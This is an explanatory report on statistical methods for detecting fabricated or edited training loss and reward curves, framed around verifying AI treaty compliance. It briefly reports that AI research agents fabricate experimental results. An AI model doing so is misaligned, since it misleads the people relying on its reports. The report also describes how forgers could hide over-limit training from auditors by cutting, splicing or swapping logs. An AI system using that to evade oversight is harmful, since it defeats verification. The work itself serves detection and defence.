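# Statistical forensics for detecting fabricated loss and reward curves

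## What training curves record and how they can be falsified

A training curve is a plot of a quantity, usually the loss or the reward, logged while a machine-learning model trains. Developers use these curves to check whether a run is healthy and publish them in technical reports. They also offer them as evidence that a run took place, or that it went as they describe. But a log is a file of numbers, and whoever owns the file can change it. Statistical forensics here means examining the numbers for signs that they did not come from the run the developer describes. In this report, the forger is whoever submits a false curve, and the auditor is whoever must decide whether a submitted curve is genuine.

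### From a batch of text to a logged number

A language model is a function with a very large number of adjustable weights. Given a piece of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training changes the weights in steps. In each step the computer draws a batch of examples, runs the model over them and measures how badly it predicted the tokens that actually came next. For a batch of $N$ tokens the loss is

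$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the token that really followed. Since the logarithm is the natural one, the unit is the nat, and the log records nats per token. A model that guesses evenly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens scores $\ln 128{,}256 \approx 11.8$. A loss of 2.58 means that the right token got a probability of about 7.6% on (geometric) average.

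Next the computer calculates the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Then it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest version, $w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t g_t$, where $w_t$ and $g_t$ are the weights and gradient at step $t$, and the learning rate $\eta_t$ scales the move. Large runs mostly use optimizers that replace the raw gradient with running averages of past gradients, but the learning rate still scales the move. Developers usually fix a learning-rate schedule in advance, often a short rise followed by a long decline.

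Each step changes the model very slightly and uses a completely new batch of text, so neighbouring values in the log differ and the loss curve looks jagged up close. The residual is the gap between a logged value and the smooth trend around it.

### What a log holds

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) documents one real run in unusual detail. The model has 1.61 billion parameters (weights) and trained on 400 billion tokens in 80,957 steps on 48 chips. For most of the run, each batch held 1,152 sequences of 4,096 tokens, about 4.7 million tokens in total. The learning rate rose for 667 steps and then fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak. The gradient norm (the length of the gradient vector) had a median of 0.129 and a maximum of 7.06, at step 247. The median time per step was 28.0 seconds in the main stage. The team also periodically scored the model on a fixed set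 of text held out from training. Many developers add benchmark scores.

These columns constrain one another. The run used three batch sizes, and dividing each phase's token count by its batch size gives a total within a step or two of the reported 80,957. At the median step times, the main and late phases alone take about 27 days, and the reported time for the whole run is 27.8 days. A forger who invents a loss column also has to invent the others so that these totals still agree.

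A genuine training loss can also rise for part of a run, so an auditor who assumes that it only falls will flag some genuine runs. Averaged over 2,000 steps, the training loss in this run was 2.56 after 150 billion tokens, 2.66 after 250 billion and 2.56 again after 300 billion, while the held-out loss fell throughout. Donaghy and colleagues attribute the temporary rise to the changing mix of text in the batches.

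A reward log comes from reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own attempts rather than from existing text. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes the usual loop, in which the model acts in an environment such as a search engine or a simulated user, a checking program scores the outcome, and the update makes successful behaviour more likely. The logged number is typically the average score over the attempts in a step, and it should rise. Reward has no natural unit like the nat, because the developer chooses the scoring rule. The model also produces the data during training, so nobody can write down the batches beforehand.

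### Where curves serve as evidence

In January 2026 the Korean startup Upstage was accused of reworking a Chinese model to make Solar Open 100B, its entry in a government programme for domestic models. The programme required training from scratch, and the science ministry looked for random initial weights and a complete trace of the training, as KoreaTechDesk reported. A day after the accusation, Upstage's chief executive showed training logs, checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and loss curves to about 70 officials and industry staff, according to Digital Today. The accuser apologised the next day, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. The curves started high and gradually fell, as expected, but that shape alone is weak evidence because anyone can draw it. Upstage also argued from the weights, so it is hard to tell how much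 the curves helped its case.

The question would matter more under an international agreement to limit AI development. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a regime in which organisations with large computing clusters declare what they use them for. The declaration includes model weights, training data and training code, and a verifier checks it with technology that keeps the contents confidential. A developer could cheat by lying about what it ran, or by truthfully declaring a run that breaks the rules and hoping that nobody notices. Examining a training curve helps only against the lie, which Baker and colleagues address under the subgoal of establishing that the developer really did the training it claims. They list undeclared runs and hidden data centres as separate problems, which examining a submitted log cannot solve.

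*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains draft treaty text that bans training runs above $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP). The limit is $10^{23}$ FLOP for post-training, meaning any later training of an existing model, including by reinforcement learning. Above $10^{22}$ FLOP, a developer must report the run before it starts, hand over all code and data for review, and use only approved techniques. The article on training does not mention loss curves, but it lets the supervising body request checkpoints and any additional documents, and a training log would be an obvious thing to ask for.

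The proposals so far rely on other methods. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them and finds that four include cryptographic proof of training and three include rerunning declared workloads. Its table has no row for statistical inspection of logs. The case for adding one is mostly that it would take fewer resources and less trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that even partial reruns need a data centre that both sides trust with each other's secrets, which it considers difficult to achieve. Inspecting a curve requires only a small file that reveals comparatively little.

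### What the auditor may hold

An auditor who has only the curve can check no more than whether the numbers look like the output of some training run. Their digits, jaggedness and occasional jumps are all relevant.

An auditor who knows the declared model size, batch size, learning-rate schedule and amount of data can test a curve more strictly, by checking whether it fits those settings. For example, the OPEN-1B run doubled its batch size for the last tenth of training. Averaging over twice as many tokens should make the loss less noisy from that point on, and a forger who forgot this would produce a curve with too much noise in that last tenth.

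An auditor who has the checkpoints and the order of the data can rerun parts of the training instead of judging a curve by its appearance. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) defines a training transcript as the data, the settings needed to reproduce the run, and the series of checkpoints. In re-execution, the auditor loads one checkpoint, trains it on the recorded batches and checks whether the result matches the next checkpoint. Donaghy and colleagues took this furthest by releasing a checkpoint for every 100 steps and writing the arithmetic so that different kinds of hardware give identical bits, which lets an outsider replay any single step exactly.

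Re-execution is the stronger check where it is possible, but it requires a transcript that contains most of what a developer wants to keep secret, and the auditor needs hardware that can run the model. Statistical tests mostly need only the curve, with or without the settings. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) uses far more data than a loss curve but far less than a checkpoint. The trainer logs thirteen statistics per step, plus one for each tracked layer, and most of them describe the gradient.

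### Three ways to falsify a curve

A forger can invent a curve for a run that never happened by typing in numbers, adding random noise to a formula or asking a generative model for something plausible. One motive is to take credit for a model that the developer never trained. Another is to defeat what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, in which a data centre records what its chips did to show that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. An invented log of a harmless run would account for chip-hours that were spent on something else.

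AI research agents already fabricate results. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which is about papers written by such agents, cites a benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalidated experimental results in about 80% of the inspected cases. That figure covers results of all kinds, not curves specifically. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real research tasks, has an inspection checklist that includes looking for training logs with "realistic progression". The main problem for statistical forensics is defining that phrase in measurable terms.

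A subtler forgery is to edit a real curve, so that each remaining number may be genuine but the sequence is false. Cutting a stretch hides part of the training, such as a reinforcement-learning phase that exceeded the post-training limit or used an unapproved technique. Smoothing hides instability. Repeating a stretch covers for training that the developer skipped, and Nguyen and colleagues test for this by comparing each step with the step one full pass through the data earlier. Choi and colleagues study a related trick with checkpoints, which they call gluing, where the forger joins the start of one run to the end of another. The final model may have trained on undisclosed data before the join.

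A seam in a training log is weak evidence of tampering by itself, because honest logs have them too. Engineering problems split the OPEN-1B run into seven segments, each restarted from an earlier checkpoint. The absence of a seam is even weaker evidence that a log is complete if the hidden phase came last. Reinforcement learning usually follows the main training, so a forger can cut it from the end of the log and leave a shorter curve in which every number is correct.

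A third option is to submit a real curve from a different run. A developer who trained on forbidden data might present the log of a clean run, or pass off a small model's log as that of a large one. *Beyond fabrication* draws a similar distinction in agents' papers, between numbers that no experiment produced and real numbers reported for the wrong experiment. Because the curve is real, an auditor can expose the swap only if the curve conflicts with the declared settings or with evidence from outside the log. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes one source of such evidence. A verifier records and timestamps fingerprints of all traffic in and out of a data centre, and the developer must later show that its declared work matches them. The swap requires a whole extra run, or almost no work if the forger already has a suitable log.

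### Two kinds of error

Detection is a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the curve came from an honest run of the declared procedure, and the auditor rejects it when some statistic falls too far outside the range that honest runs produce. The auditor can then go wrong by flagging an honest curve (a false positive) or by accepting a forged one (a false negative). Nguyen and colleagues set a bound on each:

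$$\Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{honest record}] \ge 1 - \text{FP}, \qquad \Pr[\text{accept} \mid \text{forged record}] \le \text{FN}$$

Choi and colleagues' definition has the same form, with both error probabilities well below one half. A stricter threshold lowers FN and raises FP.

The bound on false positives is easier to establish than the bound on detection. To estimate the false-positive rate, the auditor runs the test on many honest curves and counts the flags. The detection bound has to hold for any forgery an attacker could devise, but the auditor can measure detection only on known kinds of forgery, so a published detection rate applies only to the kinds tested.

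When forgeries are rare, even a test with a low false positive rate can flag mostly honest curves. Suppose that one submitted curve in 100 is forged, and that a test catches 90% of forgeries while flagging 5% of honest runs. Among 1,000 curves, it flags 9 forged ones and about 50 honest ones, so roughly 85% of its flags are false. Such a flag can help inspectors decide where to look next, but it is much too weak to justify accusing a state of breaking a treaty. For ambiguous findings in general, Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response that starts with requests for clarification and focused investigations and escalates to pausing clusters or partial penalties.

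To detect fabricated curves, an auditor must know what honest ones look like. Most computations can be checked by repeating them and comparing the outputs, but Nguyen and colleagues explain that this does not work for training, because two runs from different random starting weights end with different, equally valid results. The auditor therefore needs more than one reference run to measure the noise floor, which is the variation between honest runs that differ only in their random seed.

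According to Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*, the compliance software for MLPerf, an industry benchmark of training speed, already compares each submitted run with reference runs and looks for submissions that converge faster than the reference. Nguyen and colleagues have the verifier train a reference model, which is practical for the networks they tested, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Hardly any auditor could do the same for a frontier model, so auditors will have to use public logs instead. The *K2-Horizon* release has logs from 58 training runs and 380 checkpoints, across six models from 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. Because those runs cover successive stages of different models, they show the variety of honest curves better than the noise floor. A developer with an unusual recipe may also produce honest curves that resemble none of the public ones, and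 a test calibrated on public runs would then probably flag that developer too often.

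## Digit, rounding and variance tests from research-fraud detection

Scientists who investigate fraud often have only a column of numbers and no way to repeat the measurement. Most of their tests rely on the assumption that people are bad at imitating chance and so invent numbers that are too even or too alike. That assumption is weaker for training curves, because a forger who needs 80,000 values will generate them with a program instead of typing them. Several of the tests also require the data to have properties that training logs lack, so they flag genuine runs.

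### Researchers who fabricated data on request

The best evidence on how well these tests work comes from *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (Hartgerink, Voelkel and colleagues, 2019). The researchers asked psychologists to invent data, then tried to tell it apart from genuine results of the same experiments. Those results came from the Many Labs projects, in which many laboratories ran identical studies and none had much to gain by cheating.

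In the first study, 39 researchers made up means and standard deviations for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary starting number to pull people's estimates towards it. The genuine data came from 36 laboratories. In the second study, 28 researchers made up data for the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. They supplied a mean response time and a standard deviation for each of 25 imaginary participants in two conditions. The genuine data came from 21 laboratories. Researchers in both studies could earn a bonus if their data were among the three hardest to detect.

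The table below gives the AUC of each test, the chance that it scores a random fabricated dataset as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value far below 0.5 means that the test usually scored the genuine data as more suspicious. For tests with several versions, the table gives the range.

| Test | Invented summary statistics | Invented individual data |
| --- | --- | --- |
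| First digits (Benford's law) | – | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Final digits | – | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Random groups that match too closely | 0.50 to 0.52 | – |
| Standard deviations that are too alike | 0.26 to 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Correlations between columns | – | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Size of the claimed effect | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |

The digit tests did no better than guessing, and the tests that worked all require knowing how the real quantity behaves. The samples are small, however, and Hartgerink and colleagues warn that the perfect score is probably specific to their sample.

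### First digits

In many collections of numbers, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the probability of first digit $d$ as

$$P(d) = \log_{10}\left(1 + \frac{1}{d}\right)$$

so 30.1% of the numbers should start with 1, 17.6% with 2 and only 4.6% with 9. The formula is the share of a logarithmic scale that numbers starting with $d$ take up, so it suits data that spread fairly evenly over several factors of ten. To apply the test, the auditor counts the first digits and computes

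$$\chi^2 = \sum_{d=1}^{9} \frac{(O_d - E_d)^2}{E_d}$$

where $O_d$ is the observed count and $E_d$ the expected one. If the law holds, $\chi^2$ exceeds 15.5 only 5% of the time.

Hartgerink and colleagues say the test requires a quantity with a true zero and a range of at least 1 to 1,000,000, without cut-offs or a preference for round numbers. Crone (2025), in *Can statistical methods reliably detect fraudulent data?*, gives a range of 1 to 100,000 and adds that the test needs at least 250 observations. Financial records can meet these conditions, and auditors use the test on them.

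A loss curve covers too narrow a range for a first-digit test based on Benford's law. It starts near 11 or 12 and falls to between 2 and 3, which is less than a factor of ten, and it spends nearly all its steps at the bottom of that range. For long stretches of the OPEN-1B run, nearly every value starts with a 2. Just 100 values starting with 2 give a $\chi^2$ of about 468, so the test would reject practically every genuine loss curve.

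The other columns are hardly better suited to a Benford's law test. A pass/fail reward must lie between 0 and 1. The median and maximum gradient norms in the OPEN-1B run differ by less than a factor of 100. The running token count spans almost five orders of magnitude, but it rises by nearly the same amount at each step, so it does not follow Benford's law either.

Response times have the same problem, since nobody responds in under 50 milliseconds and few people take more than 2,000. When Hartgerink and colleagues tested mean response times against Benford's law, all 28 fabricated datasets and all 21 genuine ones failed. The AUC was below 0.04 because the fabricated means were closer to the law. An auditor should not use this test on loss and reward.

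### Final digits

The last digit of a precise measurement is close to random, so each of the ten digits should appear about 10% of the time. The auditor can check this with the same $\chi^2$ statistic, whose 5% threshold for ten digits is 16.9. The usual rule of thumb is to use at least 50 values.

The last digit is uniform only if the noise is wide compared with ten units of that digit. If a loss fluctuates with a standard deviation of 0.02 and the log prints four decimals, the last digit runs through all ten values every 0.001, or twenty times within one standard deviation. Any departure from uniformity is then far too small to measure. In this respect, a training log suits the test better than most laboratory data.

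Printing can itself leave a pattern in the last digits. Some software drops trailing zeros, so that 2.5840 appears as 2.584, and an auditor who reads the last printed digit will never find a 0. If the software stores the loss in bfloat16, a coarse number format common in machine learning, values between 2 and 4 can only be multiples of 1/64. When these are printed to four decimals, with exact ties rounded to the even digit as usual, the last digit is never 3 or 7. With 80,000 values, the standard error on each digit's share is about 0.1 percentage points, so a harmless quirk that moves one digit from 10% to 10.5% would be enough to flag an honest run.

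Adding computer-generated noise to a smooth curve makes the last digits uniform, so a forger who does this passes the last-digit test even without planning for it. The test is therefore useful only for numbers that a person typed, such as a short table of evaluation scores at 60 checkpoints.

Even there the evidence is discouraging. In the Stroop study, the test flagged at most 2 of the 28 fabricated datasets, along with 2 of the 21 genuine ones. Nineteen of the 28 researchers had used a random number generator, which could explain the failure, but the other nine researchers' datasets were no easier to detect (AUCs from 0.32 to 0.44). However, each test used only 25 values, half the recommended minimum, so the test might still work on longer typed columns.

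### Averages that cannot occur

The GRIM test (granularity-related inconsistency of means) uses only arithmetic. If $N$ people each give a whole-number score, the scores add up to a whole number $S$, and the mean is $S/N$. A mean $M$ reported to $D$ decimals is possible only if some whole number lies in the interval

$$\left[\,(M - 0.5 \times 10^{-D})\,N,\; (M + 0.5 \times 10^{-D})\,N\,\right)$$

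This check does not apply to a loss, because the loss on a batch can take practically any value, but it does apply to the average of pass/fail rewards in reinforcement learning. If a step consists of 512 attempts, each scoring 0 or 1, the average must be a multiple of 1/512. A log that reports 0.413 for that step is wrong, because the nearest possible averages are $211/512 = 0.4121$ and $212/512 = 0.4141$, which round to 0.412 and 0.414.

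There are 513 possible averages and 1,001 three-decimal numbers from 0 to 1, so a made-up average passes about half the time. The chance that twenty made-up averages all pass is less than 1 in 600,000. If the log prints four decimals, only about 5% of made-up averages pass. The test weakens as the number of attempts grows. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) gives the limit as $N = 10^D$, where $N$ is the number of attempts and $D$ is the number of decimals, so with 1,000 attempts or more, any three-decimal average passes.

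Rounding tests also work on benchmark scores. If a benchmark has 200 questions with one attempt each, the percentage correct must be a multiple of 0.5, so a reported 71.3% cannot be right.

The test's weakness is that it assumes the auditor knows exactly what went into the average. If three of the 512 attempts timed out and the software discarded them, 210 successes in 509 attempts give 0.4126, which the log rounds to 0.413. If the checking program awards half a point for partly correct answers, the step size falls to 1/1,024, and $423/1{,}024$ also rounds to 0.413. If the score includes a penalty for long answers, or the log prints a running average over several steps, the reported value is no longer limited to multiples of a fixed step. So 0.413 is impossible only if the declared scoring rule was used and all 512 attempts were counted.

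According to the 2026 preprint, a critic of the "Smell of Sex" psychology studies found several means that looked impossible. The original researchers replied that each participant's score combined two or three ratings, which changes the denominator from $N$ to $2N$ or $3N$ and makes some of those means possible. The preprint recommends stating a GRIM failure conditionally, as an inconsistency that exists if the scores were whole numbers and $N$ is correct.

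GRIM also finds honest mistakes. In *The GRIM Test*, Brown and Heathers (2017) found at least one inconsistent mean in 36 of the 71 recent psychology articles they could test. It would be surprising if half of those articles were fraudulent. Crone compared 70 psychology papers that journals had retracted for fabrication or falsification with 366 similar papers. Of the testable means, 98.0% passed in the retracted papers and 98.5% in the others. Crone often had to infer the group sizes, which adds noise, but the results show no sign that fabricators get the arithmetic wrong more often than honest researchers. Fabricators may even be more careful, since the retracted papers had fewer misreported p-values.

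A forger can satisfy GRIM with one extra line of code that draws a whole number of successes at random and divides it by 512. The test mainly catches someone who draws the average itself from a smooth curve and forgets that a real average would come from counts.

### Traces of the number format

Every number a computer stores, including the loss, falls on a similar grid because the computer keeps a fixed number of binary digits. The gaps in the grid double at each power of two. Float32 keeps 24 significant binary digits, so its values between 2 and 4 are $2^{-22}$ apart, or about 0.00000024. Bfloat16 keeps only 8, so the gap there is $2^{-6}$, or about 0.0156. Between 8 and 16, where a loss curve starts, both gaps are four times as large.

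Rounding to bfloat16 is easy to see in a loss log. A loss rounded to bfloat16 can take only seven values between 2.5 and 2.6, so the log would keep repeating values such as 2.5625 and 2.5781. If a developer says its software stored the loss in bfloat16, a log with values like 2.5703 contradicts the claim.

The float32 grid is visible only if the log keeps all the digits. In a log with four decimals, each printed value covers about 420 possible float32 values. Python, the language of most training code, usually works in double precision, which keeps 53 binary digits, so the float32 number nearest to 2.58 prints in full as 2.5799999237060547. A forger who generates noise in double precision will produce equally long numbers, but only about one double-precision number in 537 million lies exactly on the float32 grid. The auditor can convert each logged value to float32 and back and see whether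 it changes. Checking even one value this way is nearly conclusive about whether it came straight from a float32 calculation.

It is harder to tell whether a logged value should match a particular floating-point format. Software that trains in bfloat16 often calculates the loss in float32. If 48 chips each report a bfloat16 loss and the software averages them, the possible averages are only 0.0003 apart. If the logging code averages ten steps in double precision, the results will fall off the float32 grid even in an honest run. The auditor therefore needs to know the logging code, or at least have a genuine log from the same software.

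A forger can easily correct the number format too, since a single command rounds a whole column to float32. A more thorough forger could feed invented values to the developer's real logging software, which would produce the right format automatically. The format check is therefore useful for catching careless forgers, but passing it is very weak evidence that the values are real.

Traces of this kind helped a committee at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory conclude in 2002 that the physicist Victor Ninov had fabricated evidence for the creation of element 118. One piece of that evidence was a passage in a data-analysis program's log, timestamped 12:54 on 7 May 2001. The passage did not appear in two analyses of the same data later that afternoon. Its lines had two dashes where the later output had a program label. The system wrote dashes when somebody copied another file into the log.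 The log's pages had 63 to 68 lines except in five places, one of them around the false passage. The timestamps also implied that the program had analysed 200 megabytes in five seconds, which the computer could not do.

A software fault could not explain the false passage in Ninov's log either. The log's clock added up all the preceding time differences, so an error within the passage should have shifted every later reading. The times within the passage differed from those in the later analysis, but the times after it matched exactly.

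Training logs allow the same kind of check because they contain timestamps and running token counts. The timestamps of a genuine log like OPEN-1B's cover about a month, with pauses wherever the run stopped. A script that sends invented losses to the real logging software would finish within minutes, so the forger has to falsify the timestamps as well. This is more work than rounding to float32, but still not much.

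### Standard deviations that are too alike

If an experimenter measures $n$ values from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the sample standard deviation will differ from $\sigma$ by roughly $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$. People who invent results tend to forget this variation and write down nearly the same standard deviation for every group.

*Just post it* (Simonsohn, 2012) tests whether the standard deviations reported for different groups are too similar. One of its cases was a paper by Lawrence Sanna and colleagues on whether people act more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger to eat. The mean amounts differed widely (about 40, 66 and 86 grams), but the standard deviations were 25.65, 25.09 and 24.58. With 15 people per group, each standard deviation should have a standard error of about $25.11/\sqrt{30}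 = 4.58$, whereas the standard deviation of the three reported values was only 0.54.

To find out how unlikely this was, Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times. Each simulation drew three groups of 15 from normal distributions with the reported means and a common standard deviation of 25.11. Giving all three groups the same true standard deviation favours the accused, because groups with different true standard deviations would produce such similar results even less often. In 1.3% of the simulations, the standard deviations were at least as similar as those in the paper.

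He acknowledges that one result at 1.3% is weak evidence, so he divided the spread in each of the paper's three experiments by its standard error and averaged the results. Only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers were as uniform. He then looked for innocent explanations. Papers by other researchers who used similar methods had much more varied standard deviations. When he obtained the raw data and resampled from it instead of assuming a normal distribution, the probability stayed about the same, at 11 in 100,000.

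Simonsohn's second case was a study by Dirk Smeesters. Its group means were too similar, with a probability of 21 in 100,000 that means this close would arise by chance. The individual scores in the raw data were also too evenly spread. The two anomalies were almost uncorrelated in simulations, so they were nearly independent evidence. Both Sanna and Smeesters resigned after their universities investigated.

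The counterpart in machine learning is a table of results over several random seeds. Developers often repeat a small run with different seeds, which change the starting weights and usually the order of the data, and report the mean and standard deviation of the final loss. Suppose a developer compares two training recipes at six model sizes, with five seeds for each combination. If the final losses are normally distributed and both recipes are equally noisy, the two standard deviations at a given size will be within 10% of each other about 14% of the time. The probability of this happening at all six sizes is about 8 in a million. With three seeds, the chance at each size falls to about 9.5%, because standard deviations calculated from three values vary more.

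An honest table could fail for several reasons. The most obvious is rounding. If the true standard deviations are around 0.01 and the table has two decimals, most of them will round to 0.01, which is why Simonsohn rounded his simulated results to the same precision as the published ones. Both recipes may also have used the same five seeds. If a seed that gives one recipe a good result tends to do the same for the other, their standard deviations will be more alike than the calculation allows.

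Comparing the standard deviations in pairs also matters, because pooling all twelve would assume that small and large models are equally noisy. Hartgerink and colleagues made this kind of mistake in their planned analysis of the anchoring data, where they pooled answers in miles with numbers of births. One version of the test had an AUC of 0.26, and another flagged every dataset, fabricated or genuine. After they grouped the standard deviations by experiment and condition, the AUC rose to between 0.76 and 0.83. At a strict threshold, the regrouped test caught 9 of the 39 fabricated datasets and flagged none of the 36 genuine ones.

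A random number generator helps a forger less against variance tests than against final-digit tests. In the Stroop study, the similarity test separated fabricated from genuine data perfectly whether or not the fabricator had used a generator. This is probably because a generator supplies chance variation around whatever values its user chooses, and the researchers fabricating the data did not know how much real response times vary from person to person. A forger who simulates five seeds per training recipe would automatically get the scatter among the standard deviations right, but would still have to know how large the noise should be.

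This limits the test to fairly cheap experiments, because nobody is likely to train a frontier model five times. For a single large run, the auditor has to look at the step-to-step noise in its curve.

### The same noise in two curves

Fabricators can copy real noise instead of inventing it, but the same noise may then appear in data that should be independent. The best-known example is the case of Jan Hendrik Schön, a Bell Labs physicist who reported results on organic materials. Physics Today's *Bell Labs Convenes Committee to Investigate Questions of Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that colleagues noticed curves with identical noise at both ends in two of his papers on different materials. When they overlaid the curves, every fluctuation in the noise matched. Paul McEuen of Cornell then found part of the same noise in a third paper, on another material.

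Bell Labs appointed a committee to investigate Schön, and its *Report of the Investigation Committee on the Possibility of Scientific Misconduct* (Beasley, Datta and colleagues, 2002) found misconduct in 16 of the 24 allegations examined. Schön had deleted nearly all his raw data and had no working devices left, so the committee could not establish whether any of the claimed effects were real. But drafts of the papers still contained the numbers behind the figures. Physics Today's *Investigation Finds that One Lucent Physicist Engaged in Scientific Misconduct* (2002) reports that one curve in a figure was another curve multiplied by 3.96, except at a single point. Elsewhere, Schön had replaced measurements with a mathematical function because he thought a smoother curve would look better. Another paper claimed a precision that would have required about 5,000 measurements.

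For training curves, the auditor can subtract the smooth trend from each of two logs and correlate the residuals. If the residuals are independent, the correlation over 10,000 steps should be within about 0.02 of zero. Multiplying a curve by a positive constant or shifting it up does not change the correlation, so the test detects copies altered in these ways as well as exact ones.

Exact repeats within one log are even easier to find. If a flat stretch of curve has a noise standard deviation of 0.02 and values are printed to four decimals, two unrelated steps show the same value about once in 700 comparisons. A log of 80,957 steps has over three billion pairs of positions to compare, so runs of three matching values will occur by chance, but the expected number of runs of five in the whole log is only about 0.00002. Chance therefore cannot explain even a ten-step stretch that a forger has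 pasted in unaltered.

Matching noise in training curves can have innocent explanations that Schön did not have. Two runs that use the same batches in the same order will share some of their noise, since a batch of difficult text is difficult for both models. A developer who restarts a run from a checkpoint and repeats the same batches may also record some steps twice with identical values. The auditor can check both explanations against the declared data order and the step numbers. Shared batches should make the noise of different models correlated but not identical, and a restart should repeat values at the same step numbers. Neither explains identical noise in runs that supposedly used different data.

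A forger can try to hide copied noise by mixing in fresh noise, but even with equal amounts of each, the copy's correlation with the original is still about 0.7, which is obvious over thousands of steps. However, the auditor needs the original for comparison. Schön's colleagues could find the matches because he had published all the curves, whereas a developer can copy noise from a run it never released.

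### Thresholds from theory and from genuine data

The Stroop results show that genuine data can fail any of these tests if the data do not fit the test's model. Real response times do not follow the simple model behind the similarity test's p-value, so the test gave every dataset in the study, including all 21 genuine ones, a p-value of 0.006 or less. An investigator who used the usual threshold of 0.05 would have accused everyone. The test separated the fabricated data from the genuine data only when Hartgerink and colleagues ranked the datasets against each other, but that separation was perfect. They conclude that a test of this sort needs genuine data on the same topic as a reference.

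The same holds for correlations between columns, which reached AUCs of up to 0.83. People with slower average response times also tend to vary more, and this correlation had the wrong strength in the fabricated data. A training log has many columns that could be correlated in this way. Someone who generates the loss and the gradient norm separately will miss any correlation between them, but an auditor needs to measure it in genuine logs from comparable runs to know how strong it should be.

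## Step-to-step noise in a loss curve

A single log holds thousands of loss values, and statistical theory partly predicts how much neighbouring values should differ. An auditor can estimate this variation from the batch size and, if they also know which text went into each batch, can predict many of the curve's individual rises and falls.

### Where the noise comes from

Most of the step-to-step noise probably arises because some batches happen to contain harder text than others. The logged loss would therefore fluctuate even if the weights did not change.

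Each update also moves the weights partly in a random direction, because the gradient from one batch is only an estimate of the gradient over all the data. The next update starts from where the last one left the weights, so a model that has drifted into a slightly worse position will stay slightly worse for many steps.

Floating-point rounding adds a much smaller disturbance. Computers round after every operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The chips in a large cluster do not always add in the same order. The effect on one step is tiny, but it changes the weights and compounds over later steps.

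In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 24 copies of an image generator with identical starting weights, data order and injected noise, so that only rounding could make them differ. The final weights typically ended up 5% to 6% of their norm apart. The copies' scores on FID, a standard measure of image quality, had a standard deviation of only 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied. FID is not a loss, but this suggests that rounding changes the exact values in an honest run without changing their statistical character. An auditor who repeats a run should therefore expect similar noise but not the same digits, unless the developer made the arithmetic exactly reproducible, as the OPEN-1B team did.

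A hardware change can also shift a logged metric for reasons unrelated to learning, and an auditor who saw only the shift might suspect a splice. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 12-billion-parameter language model, describes a move from 32 machines to 16 about halfway through training. The team kept the batch size fixed, but the load-balancing loss, which tracks how evenly the model spreads work among its parts, dropped noticeably. The software computes this loss from a running average over pieces of the batch, and with fewer chips, each chip averages over more pieces.

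### How much a batch should scatter

Suppose that a batch holds $B$ sequences of equal length, and that sequence $i$ has an average loss of $\ell_i$ nats per token. Across the training data, these values have a standard deviation of $s$, the per-sequence spread. The logged loss is the mean of the $\ell_i$. The variances of independent quantities add, so for fixed weights

$$\operatorname{Var}(L) = \frac{1}{B^2}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\operatorname{Var}(\ell_i) = \frac{s^2}{B}, \qquad \text{scatter} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{B}}.$$

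A batch four times as large halves the scatter, and one twice as large cuts it by 29%.

*K2-Horizon* contains enough numbers to try this on a frontier-scale run. In the first phase of training, its 375-billion-parameter flagship used 33,554,432 tokens per step, or 4,096 sequences of 8,192 tokens. At one step the loss jumped from 0.89 to 1.07, which the team puts at about 15 times the usual fluctuation. One fluctuation is then about $0.18/15 = 0.012$ nats, and the implied per-sequence spread is

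$$s \approx 0.012 \times \sqrt{4096} = 0.012 \times 64 \approx 0.77 \text{ nats}.$$

Because the inputs are rounded, anything from about 0.70 to 0.84 would fit.

That is a large spread for a mean of 0.89, but it is plausible for a mixture of web pages, code and synthetic reasoning text. If a quarter of the sequences averaged a loss of 2 nats per token and the rest averaged 0.5, the mean would be 0.875 and the spread 0.65, even with no variation within either group.

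The calculation has to use the number of sequences, not tokens, because tokens in the same document tend to be easy or hard to predict together. If all 33.6 million tokens were independent, a fluctuation of 0.012 would require individual token losses to have a standard deviation of about 70 nats, while guessing uniformly over the model's vocabulary gives a loss of only 12.4 nats.

Several assumptions could still be wrong:

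- The team measured the usual fluctuation from the median distance between the loss and a rolling median over the preceding 1% of the run. It therefore includes some wandering of the weights and some of the downward trend, so the true per-sequence spread is probably a bit below 0.77.
- The sequences may not be independent. If long documents each fill four sequences of the same batch, and those four are equally hard, there are effectively a quarter as many sequences and the scatter doubles.
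- The developer may fix the share of web text, code and so on in every batch. Differences between the groups then no longer contribute, and the scatter falls.

Language-model training normally samples without replacement, which barely changes the noise. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018) derive the same rule for gradients in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* and note that, without replacement, the variance scales as $1/B - 1/D$, where $D$ is the size of the dataset. The flagship's first phase used about 860 million sequences, so the correction is a few parts in a million.

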